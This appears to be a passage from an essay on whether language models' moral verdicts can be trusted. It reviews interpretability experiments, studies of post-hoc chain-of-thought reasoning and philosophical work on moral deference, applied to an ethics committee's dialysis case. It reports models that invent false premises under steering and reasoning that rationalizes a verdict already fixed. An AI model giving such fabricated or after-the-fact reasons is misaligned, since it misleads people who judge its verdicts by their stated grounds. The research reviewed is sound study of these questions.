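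In each model, they examined ten attention heads that had seemed specific to moral verdicts in an earlier set of pairs. For each new pair, they patched every head in turn and calculated the ten heads' share of the total effect. Suppose the total effect is 0.60 on a moral pair, with the ten heads accounting for 0.12, and 0.30 on an etiquette pair, with the ten accounting for 0.06. Their raw effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but their share is 20% on both, so the ratio between the shares is 1.

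This correction matters a great deal because nearly every head had larger raw effects on the earlier moral prompts than on the neutral ones. In one small model, a simple comparison picked out 442 of the 512 heads as moral.

With the cue word, the average ratio across the 14 models was 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07. Without it, the ratio was 0.90, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.96. Both intervals fall between 0.8 and 1.25, the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful preference. So the ten heads contribute about as much to a model's verdict on a guest's manners as to its verdict on cruelty to a child.

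The models also rely on these heads. With the cue, removing them reduced the preference by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other standards. When the researchers repeated the test on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a widely used collection of labelled moral cases, removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. In steering tests, a direction computed only from pairs about things like tents and manners also shifted moral verdicts in all 14 models.

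The ten heads may respond to what is good or bad for people, whether or not anyone has done anything. Liga and colleagues added pairs in which something merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the cue, the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on those in which someone is careless or rude.

The researchers also studied features, which are items in a large learned dictionary that a program uses to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few parts. The features that had separated moral from neutral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally". They were 70 to 99% as active on descriptive phrases that ended in "is morally", such as the one about the harvest after steady rain, as on moral phrases. When the researchers removed the word, activity on the moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its former level. Someone who had found these features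 using only prompts that ended in "morally" could easily have mistaken them for a detector of moral content. However, the dictionaries captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so they may have missed features that do respond to content.

The models distinguished moral matters from others. Given five examples and asked to complete "is a matter of", they picked the annotators' standard 81 to 92% of the time, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. In seven of the eight smaller models tested, removing or altering the direction for moral words weakened the preference on moral pairs by only 2 to 11%, and affected other pairs less or not at all. A simple classifier could also read the standard from the output of the ten heads in 83% of cases, but it did equally well with ten random heads. The information seems to be spread widely through the model, and most of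 it makes little difference to the verdict.

Most of the preference remained after the researchers removed the ten heads. They used half of the new pairs to look for heads more specific to morality and tested the candidates on the other half, but none favoured moral pairs by more than the selection itself would explain. The ten heads also mattered less consistently when a model had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B" instead of finishing a sentence with an evaluative word. None of the models received the phrases as a chat message, so a chatbot's one-word "wrong" might depend on somewhat different components.

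### Whether a shared mechanism counts against moral perception

Someone might argue from these results that the models can't be perceiving or intuiting wrongness:

1. A judge perceives wrongness only if some part of the judge responds specifically to wrongness.
2. The components that move these models' moral verdicts respond just as much to rudeness and carelessness.
3. So these models don't perceive wrongness.

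The first premise is too strong, because it may not be true even of people. Liga and colleagues describe a long dispute in psychology over whether moral judgment is distinct from other evaluation. Elliot Turiel treated it as a domain of its own, which even children distinguish from convention. Jonathan Haidt, and separately Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, treated it as one use of a general capacity to evaluate conduct. If Haidt, Sripada and Stich are right, the onlooker in the exam hall condemns the student with the same capacity she would use to judge a guest who ignored his host. That wouldn't show that she failed to notice the cheating, just as using the same eyes to see a chair and a snake doesn't show that we failed to see the snake.

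Audi's account allows for this too, since a rude remark can also prompt the feeling that a deed doesn't fit the situation. He holds that the experience is moral because of its connection with the facts that make the act wrong.

Brain imaging suggests how one mechanism could handle different moral concerns. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, these concerns produce overlapping activity in people's brains, but researchers can still tell the patterns apart. The imaging studies compare moral concerns with one another, so they don't settle whether the brain treats cruelty and bad manners alike. But they show that a shared mechanism can carry distinct information, and Liga and colleagues also found this in models.

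A shared mechanism would be a problem if it prevented a model from telling which standard should take priority. For example, interrupting a speaker is rude, but you should do it if the building is on fire. The 227 pairs can't test this, because the researchers dropped pairs in which a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. The closest test was a set of 23 twins, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. The models judged the harm to someone else more severely in 11 of 28 combinations of model and wording, and less severely in none. That difference is sensible, but the twins don't involve a conflict between standards.

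The equal ratio also doesn't show whether the models respond to reasons or to cues. The word "mocking", for example, is unpleasant almost wherever it appears. A model that understood what was wrong in each case could use the same ten heads for cruelty, carelessness and bad manners, but so could a model that only registered unpleasant words.

### Moral concerns and ways of asking

Other studies have found more that is specific to morality, partly because they made different comparisons. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* compared the directions of its probes for six moral concerns by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The average cosine was 0.26 for the moral concerns and 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. So the model represents the concerns mostly separately, but they have something in common. The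 study leaves open whether this common part is moral or just emotional. Given the results from the 14 models, it could also be evaluation in general.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used a harder comparison. It contrasted five moral concerns with breaches of ordinary social norms, in models of up to 70 billion parameters, and still found a separate direction for each concern. Steering along a direction changed the model's answers to the matching items of a moral questionnaire, roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. These directions can therefore influence what a model says about its values, but steering might affect its verdicts less, because the values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in one questionnaire were a poor guide to their verdicts on cases in another.

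Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters whether an act was acceptable, judged either by a rule or by its effects. One direction in the models' activations tracked which kind of question the model had received, and an almost unrelated direction tracked whether the act was permissible. Adding either direction shifted the verdicts, but removing them barely changed them. The models can therefore reach the same verdicts without these directions.

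The first direction seems to reflect how a question is worded more than how the model thinks about it, and Shi doesn't claim that the models contain a duty-based and a consequence-based way of thinking. On 32 newly worded questions, a simple keyword search identified the kind of question 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the probe. When a question mentioned neither rules nor effects, activity along the first direction didn't predict which kind of reasoning the model then used.

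### Whether the written reasons produced the verdict

Haidt holds that people form moral intuitions quickly and then rationalize them more slowly. Moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a verdict after their reasons fail, is part of the evidence. A model might also reach its verdict before it writes its reasons, even when the reasons appear before the answer. We can test this more directly in a model than in a person, because we can read the model's activity before it starts to reason and delete the reasoning afterwards.

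Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did both with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They applied a probe just before each model began to write its reasoning, and checked how well the probe predicted the final answer. Their measure is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random case the model will answer "yes" than to a random case it will answer "no". This chance is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one.

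One of the four tasks asked whether a piece of everyday conduct was acceptable. On that task, the probes predicted a model's answer almost perfectly before it had written any reasoning, scoring between 0.993 and 0.998. Reasoning changed accuracy by less than three percentage points in every model, and replacing the written reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of any model's answers. On logic puzzles, where reasoning sometimes improved accuracy a lot, the probes scored only 0.69 to 0.88.

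They then steered the models towards the opposite answer. Sometimes a model invented a false premise to support it. For example, one model correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible. After steering, it accepted the sentence and explained that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning stayed accurate but the conclusion didn't follow from it. So a model can produce a fluent argument for a verdict because something other than that argument has already determined the verdict.

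This experiment shows what a model can do when researchers interfere with it, but gives little evidence of how often a model invents support on its own. The researchers also kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so the steering may have partly affected the answer directly. The only model they tested that had special training in reasoning resisted the steering. The Messi example is not about morality, and the conduct task covers manners as well as morals.

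Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested larger models on moral cases. Five models from different companies judged 100 scenarios with thinking mode on and off (for one model, "off" meant minimal thinking). Thinking changed the usual verdict in only 1 to 9% of scenarios, but it changed the ethical theory the model named as its basis in 9 to 19%. This might suggest that thinking does more to relabel a verdict than to produce it, though some of the relabeling is ordinary variation. When a model answered the same question three times in the same mode, the named theory changed in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose usual verdict changed in 1% of scenarios, wrote an average of only 33 tokens of thinking, about a sentence or two, so its result is weak evidence about longer reflection.

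The 21 scenarios on which the models disagreed are more interesting, because a quick answer is less likely to be settled there. With thinking, the average number of model pairs that agreed on these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. The increase is too small to rely on, but it is what we would expect if reasoning mattered mainly in hard cases.

Reasoning can also affect what a model does. In an experiment in *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), two models either thought about what was at stake before choosing how to act, or did a task of the same length in which they only restated the situation. Llama-3.1 made about 30% as many norm-breaking choices after thinking about the stakes as it did after restating the situation, and OLMo-3 made a little over 70% as many. If the reasoning had been purely for show, it shouldn't have changed the choices.

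The content of the reasoning may matter as well. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had models reason about moral cases in four steps. The ethical theory that dominated the text changed from one step to the next 55 to 58% of the time. In a related test, models matched the labels on 53.4% of cases when they had to stick to one theory and 60.8% when they could mix theories. Ross rejected any single master principle, so he would probably have expected this result.

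*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* tested 13 models without looking inside them and found that some argued from high principle while choosing cruder actions. It graded both the arguments and the actions on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, and the gap between them was widest in mid-sized models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout.

For most of the models, however, language and choice went together. The association between them was 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect connection). It is also unclear what makes a choice low-stage. Someone might refuse to steal a drug because he is afraid of prison or because he thinks property rights protect everyone, and Kohlberg's stages classify his reason rather than his choice. Since other language models did the scoring, the gap between language and choice may partly reflect how they matched choices to stages.

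Together, these studies fit Haidt's picture fairly well for easy cases and less well for hard cases and for actions. The models may have learned the pattern from people. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that training on people's ratings teaches models to produce text that mimics human rationalization. But they don't claim that a model's activity has the same structure as human moral thinking, and an early answer in a model needn't involve anything like a human intuition.

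A reason given after a verdict may still be the reason for it. If the onlooker in the exam hall mentions the hidden notes only when someone asks, her explanation may still be accurate. It would be a rationalization if she had condemned the student because she disliked him. A probe that predicts a model's answer before its reasoning starts shows only that the reasoning came late. To find out whether the stated reasons produced the verdict, researchers would have to change the fact that the model cites, or patch the internal activity that represents it, and see whether the verdict changes.

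### What this adds to testing answers, and where it stops

Internal evidence is most useful when two explanations predict the same answers. If a model has condemned every student with hidden notes, we can patch the activity that carries "closed-book" and see whether the verdict depends on it. This may reveal a reliance on cues even if we haven't yet written a story that would expose it. Internal evidence can also reveal an influence that the model's written reasons omit. In the experiment with hints, a probe applied before any reasoning predicted whether a model would switch to the suggested answer about as well as another model that had read all the reasoning. Those weren't moral questions, but a similar probe might help us predict when a verdict will follow the user's opinion.

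We still need to test a model's answers to know whether an internal finding matters in use. Most of these experiments used models much smaller than today's leading ones, and outsiders can't probe a model whose weights are private. A finding may not carry over even within one model, as the weaker results for "Option A" and "Option B" showed.

Internal evidence helps much less in distinguishing a model that tracks reasons from one that tracks opinion, because both would rely on the same facts in most cases. If researchers found that a verdict depended on information about what most people think, that would be a sign of opinion-tracking. But a model could reproduce its labellers' opinions without representing them as opinions, because training could have given it the same sensitivities and blind spots.

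No experiment of this kind can show that a verdict is correct. Liga and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred the better version of each pair, but five annotators had decided which version was better. To probe for wrongness, we likewise have to start with acts that someone has already labelled wrong. The two models discussed earlier have identical weights and were trained on identically worded exam stories, but the students in one collection were cheating and those in the other had permission. A researcher who probed, patched and steered both models would find no difference between them, although only one of them is right about its students.

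## When a person may rely on a moral verdict that comes without reasons

Most people who ask a model for a moral verdict will never test the model on minimal pairs or probe its activity, but they still have to decide what to do about the verdict. Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem under the name of moral deference, which means believing a moral claim because someone else says it is true.

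### Why taking someone's word seems worse in ethics

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* uses two examples to present a puzzle from McGrath. Luc asks Sarah, who knows geography, where Tartu is, and believes her when she says Estonia. John comes to believe that eating meat is permissible, and his only reason is that Stephanie, whom he regards as a moral expert, says so. Luc's belief seems fine and John's seems suspicious. But if there are moral facts, we would expect some people to know them better than others.

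The suspicion of moral deference concerns only pure deference, in which the listener knows the ordinary facts and is as fit to judge as the speaker. A teacher who is annoyed with a disruptive student may be less fit to judge than a colleague, and can sensibly let the colleague decide what grade the student's paper deserves. When a model gives a one-word verdict, the listener can't easily tell whether deferring to it would be pure. A verdict that a patient's treatment should continue may rest on medical facts the listener doesn't know, or on a moral view she would reject.

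Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, accepts that a listener can gain moral knowledge by deferring, but thinks the listener misses out on moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in her own words. She can also work out the verdict from the reasons, and give the reasons for the verdict, in this case and in similar ones. People develop these abilities through practice and usually can't acquire them by taking someone's word. If all you know about hidden notes in an exam is that a friend called them wrong, you may not know what to think about a hidden earpiece. Hills also thinks deference affects how much credit a person deserves. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

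Hills allows that some people judge moral questions so badly that they would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but can't recognise it in subtle cases. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, allows that deferring might almost always be the right choice when finding out for oneself is burdensome. Deferring could still be less than ideal, because it would have been better to reach the same knowledge without it.

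Another explanation for our suspicion of such verdicts is that we can't tell whose moral judgment is reliable. Hills thinks this accounts for only part of the suspicion, since we have similar doubts about our own judgment and still feel that we should think the question through ourselves. She adds that we need only find someone with the right experience and good judgment on the question at hand. This helps more when the adviser is a friend who has nursed a dying parent than when it is a model, because we can't infer from a model's training that it will judge this kind of case well.

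### Lowering the risk of wronging someone

In *A Defense Of Moral Deference* (2014), Enoch argues that deference is sometimes a duty:

1. Other things equal, a person ought to minimise her risk of acting wrongly.
2. Sometimes she can do this only by deferring to a moral expert.
3. So sometimes she ought to defer.

Suppose a farm manager has to decide whether she may dock a worker's pay. She misjudges 20% of such cases, and an adviser misjudges 5%. If she decides for herself instead of relying on the adviser, she quadruples the risk of wronging the worker. He would lose the money, and her moral growth would do little to make up for that. The argument for relying on the adviser is most convincing in cases like this, where the mistake would harm someone other than the person deciding.

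Enoch still thinks there is something fishy about deference. Roughly, we want people to respond emotionally to the particular features that make an act wrong, such as the worker's empty cupboard, and someone who defers may respond only to the fact that it is wrong. He adds that we are uneasy about relying on opaque evidence of any kind in moral matters. If he is right, people who distrust a model's unexplained verdicts aren't necessarily prejudiced against machines.

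To apply the argument to a model, we need evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than the user on cases like hers. An overall accuracy figure isn't enough. If the manager relied on the model that copied its labellers' prejudice because it was 95% accurate overall, she would go from misjudging one in five of the farm workers' cases to misjudging all of them.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

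A listener with good evidence that a model is reliable must still decide how much weight to give its verdict. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two answers. According to AI preemptionism, the output of a system that is reliably better than the user should replace her own reasons. According to the total evidence view, which Lange prefers, the output should count as one reason, often a weighty one, alongside hers. His examples come from fields such as medical imaging, so we have to extend his account to cover moral verdicts.

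The argument for replacement is about track records. Suppose a model is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, a user is right in 70%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 34% of cases, and the model is right in about 79% of those. If the user always follows the model, she is right 90% of the time. If she sticks to her own view in a random half of the disagreements, she is right only 80% of the time.

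But she would lose information by ignoring her own view, even if she always followed the model. The model's verdict is right about 95% of the time when she agrees with it and 79% when she doesn't, so she would want to know whether they agree before doing something irreversible. And if she knows the farm workers and the model misjudges them, she can overrule it in only those cases and do better than either would alone.

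Lange worries that a system's general success will lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know. A user who has given up her own reasons also has little left with which to notice a mistake. Under his rule, she defers by default but holds back or thinks again if any of these conditions applies:

- The question falls outside the area in which people have validated the system.
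- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- She has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

If none of these conditions applies, she defers, so in a well-tested area Lange's rule gives much the same advice as preemptionism. The main difference is that she keeps checking. The last condition is hard to check when the verdict is a single word, because she can't see which factors went into it.

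The default also applies only to systems that have shown sustained accuracy, are checked continually, and give users some way to notice trouble. Lange thinks few current systems qualify, though some used in medical imaging come close. Systems that give moral verdicts are further from qualifying, since we can show sustained accuracy only where we know the right answers.

### Who answers for the verdict

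Both of Lange's views treat a machine's output as a possible reason for belief. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that by itself it isn't one. They start from Brandom's view that to assert something is to take on a commitment to defend it:

1. Asserting a claim is an act for which the speaker is responsible.
2. Machines can't be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines don't assert anything, and their outputs aren't testimony.
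4. So a machine's statement can justify a belief only if some person takes responsibility for it.

Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any human observer, but it hasn't claimed anything, and nobody could ask it to defend its view. Sparrow and Flenady think a model's outputs are like those squawks.

Most writers on the ethics of AI accept the second premise, though they disagree about why it is true. The step from 3 to 4 is more doubtful. Brandom allows that we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we can from a photocell. Someone who has watched a model for a long time could similarly infer that its latest verdict is probably right. Sparrow and Flenady accept this but say that the person who draws the inference is then responsible for the belief. Their conclusion is therefore more about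 who must answer for a verdict than about whether the verdict is good evidence.

They call the person who takes responsibility a voucher. She needn't understand how the model works. It may be enough that she has seen it be reliable over time and that her peers respect her judgment. If she can only answer a challenge to a verdict with "the machine said so", she has given an excuse, not a justification. In ethics, however, it is unclear what would show her that a model is reliable. She can observe that its verdicts are consistent and that she mostly agrees with them, but she may share its mistakes.

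### What people do with a model's moral advice

Hills wants listeners to weigh reasons for themselves, and Lange wants them to notice when something has gone wrong. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three experiments in Britain that suggest people do rather little of either. Participants responded to everyday dilemmas on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell his uncle a laptop for $200, then finds he could get $300 online.

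In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed source made no significant difference to their answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

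In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot about other problems and got either sensible or absurd help. The absurd chatbot, for example, told someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants rated the sensible chatbot's quality at 38 and the absurd one's at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50. The chatbot then advised them on a dilemma they had already answered. Selfish and altruistic advice led to answers about 24 points apart when it came from the sensible chatbot, and about 29 points apart when it came from the absurd one. Chance could easily explain the difference between 24 and 29.

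In the third experiment, a chatbot recommended the selfish option to 663 people, with different reasons for different groups. Some people got good reasons, some got no reasons, only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and some got nonsense, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. With no reasons, the recommendation moved answers about 7 points in the selfish direction, and good reasons didn't move them significantly further. Nonsense moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a recommendation if it seems good enough.

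In *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) also found that people accepted advice no more readily when it came with reasons. Their 1,269 participants faced a dilemma about whether to sacrifice someone, and the result was the same when the advice supposedly came from a human. The researchers suggest that people welcome any advice as an easy way out of a dilemma.

These results don't show that reasons have no effect. The averages in the third experiment imply that good reasons moved answers by roughly 10 points, and the study was too small to rule out an advantage of a few points for good reasons over none. The researchers also hadn't predicted that nonsense reasons would backfire. More importantly, the bad reasons were ridiculous, whereas current models usually give plausible-sounding reasons when they get a case wrong. Some of the "good" reasons were arguably of this kind,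 such as the claim that the uncle would probably see the broken promise as a smart financial move.

Suppose an audit finds that a model misjudges 8% of cases, but passes it because every verdict comes with reasons that users can judge for themselves. These experiments count against relying on that safeguard. Users would probably catch an absurdity like the sentient laptops, but if they accept a recommendation given without reasons, we have little reason to expect them to reject one because its reasons are weak. A warning about past mistakes might not help much either, since people followed a chatbot that had just given them nonsense. They had seen it fail on other problems, though, and a published error rate might work differently. Asking users whether they considered the reasons won't show whether the safeguard works, because participants said that good reasons had made them rethink more,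 yet they changed their answers about as much when given none. An auditor who wants to rely on users to catch errors should show them clearly wrong verdicts with plausible reasons and record how many they reject.

### An ethics committee receives a one-word answer

Pierson and Gibert observe that hospital staff ask for an ethics consultation much as they would ask for a cardiologist's opinion. Suppose a man with kidney failure and depression asks to stop dialysis, without which he will soon die. A psychiatrist thinks he can make this decision himself, but his daughter thinks he is asking because he is depressed. The hospital's ethics committee asks a model whether the hospital may stop dialysis, and the model outputs "No" with a stated confidence of 0.95.

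On Hills's view, the committee shouldn't simply adopt the model's "no". Its members can ask what would make that answer correct, for example that treating the depression might change the man's mind, and then judge that reason themselves. They will have to explain their decision to him anyway. Used like this, the model needs hardly any audit record, because its verdict only prompts the members' own thinking. But the experiments suggest that the "no" may sway them even without reasons, so they would do well to discuss the case before they see the verdict.

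On Enoch's argument, the committee should follow the model if doing so would lower the risk of wronging the man. To judge that, the committee would need error rates for both the model and itself on patients who refuse treatment, taken from cases where the right answer is clear. The record should separate mistaken "no" verdicts, which impose treatment on someone who is entitled to refuse it, from mistaken "yes" verdicts, which let someone die who might have wanted to live.

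A preemptionist committee with a record showing that the model is more reliable would accept the "no" without further checks. On Lange's view, the committee would first check his conditions. The audit would have to show whether anyone had tested the model on depressed patients who refuse treatment, and whether it leans towards one answer, as most of the models Cheung and colleagues tested leaned towards "no". The committee would also ask whether an experienced clinical ethicist disagreed, and whether it knew something that wasn't in the prompt. For example, the man might have said for years, long before he was depressed, that he would want to stop at this point.

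Sparrow and Flenady would want to know who vouches for the answer. The record would need to name a person, list the cases she had reviewed, and state which uses of the model she would defend. If there is no such person, the committee can't cite the "no" as testimony, and any member who relies on it must take responsibility for it herself.

The records that exist fall well short of this. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 short medical dilemmas, three times each. They recommend reporting a model's version, its tendency to say yes or no, its stated confidence and its repeatability. The tendency matters because a "no" carries less information when a model rarely says "yes". Llama-3-8B, a small model, said "yes" only 17% of the time, compared with 39% to 44% for the others. It also gave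 the same answer each time a dilemma was repeated, with a median stated confidence of 0.80, so a committee could not have detected this tendency from its repeatability or confidence. As Mitsuyama and colleagues stress, the study doesn't show which answers were correct, because it set no reference answers.

In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) tested three models, all now old, against the majority view of five physicians on 44 cases about patients' autonomy. The models matched the majority in 22 to 27 cases at first, and in 38 to 40 after the researchers revised the prompts. But the researchers kept revising until they could remove no more mismatches from those same 44 cases, so the later figures are poor evidence of how often the models would match the physicians' majority view on new cases.

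When Mugu and colleagues asked whether a surgeon could operate on a nine-year-old's broken elbow, Gemini answered yes. It changed its answer to no when they asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". The second question mentioned the relevant ground, and a committee that can already identify that ground has less need of the verdict. The three models also agreed with one another far more than they at first agreed with the physicians, so the committee shouldn't treat a second model's "no" as an independent opinion.

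Relying on such verdicts can cause a loss that even a good record would not show. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (van Grunsven, 2026) argues that courts help people learn to see one another justly, partly because judges have to respond to the particular person in front of them, and that handing their judgments to AI threatens this. The paper offers a philosophical argument about law rather than measurements, but an ethics committee could lose something similar if its members stopped visiting patients.

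With the records available now, the committee can't show that deferring would lower its risk, or that the model meets Lange's standard for deferring by default. The committee can still respond to the "no" by asking what it may have missed. If it realizes that treating the man's depression might change his mind, it can ask him whether he would accept a few more weeks of dialysis while doctors try to treat it.
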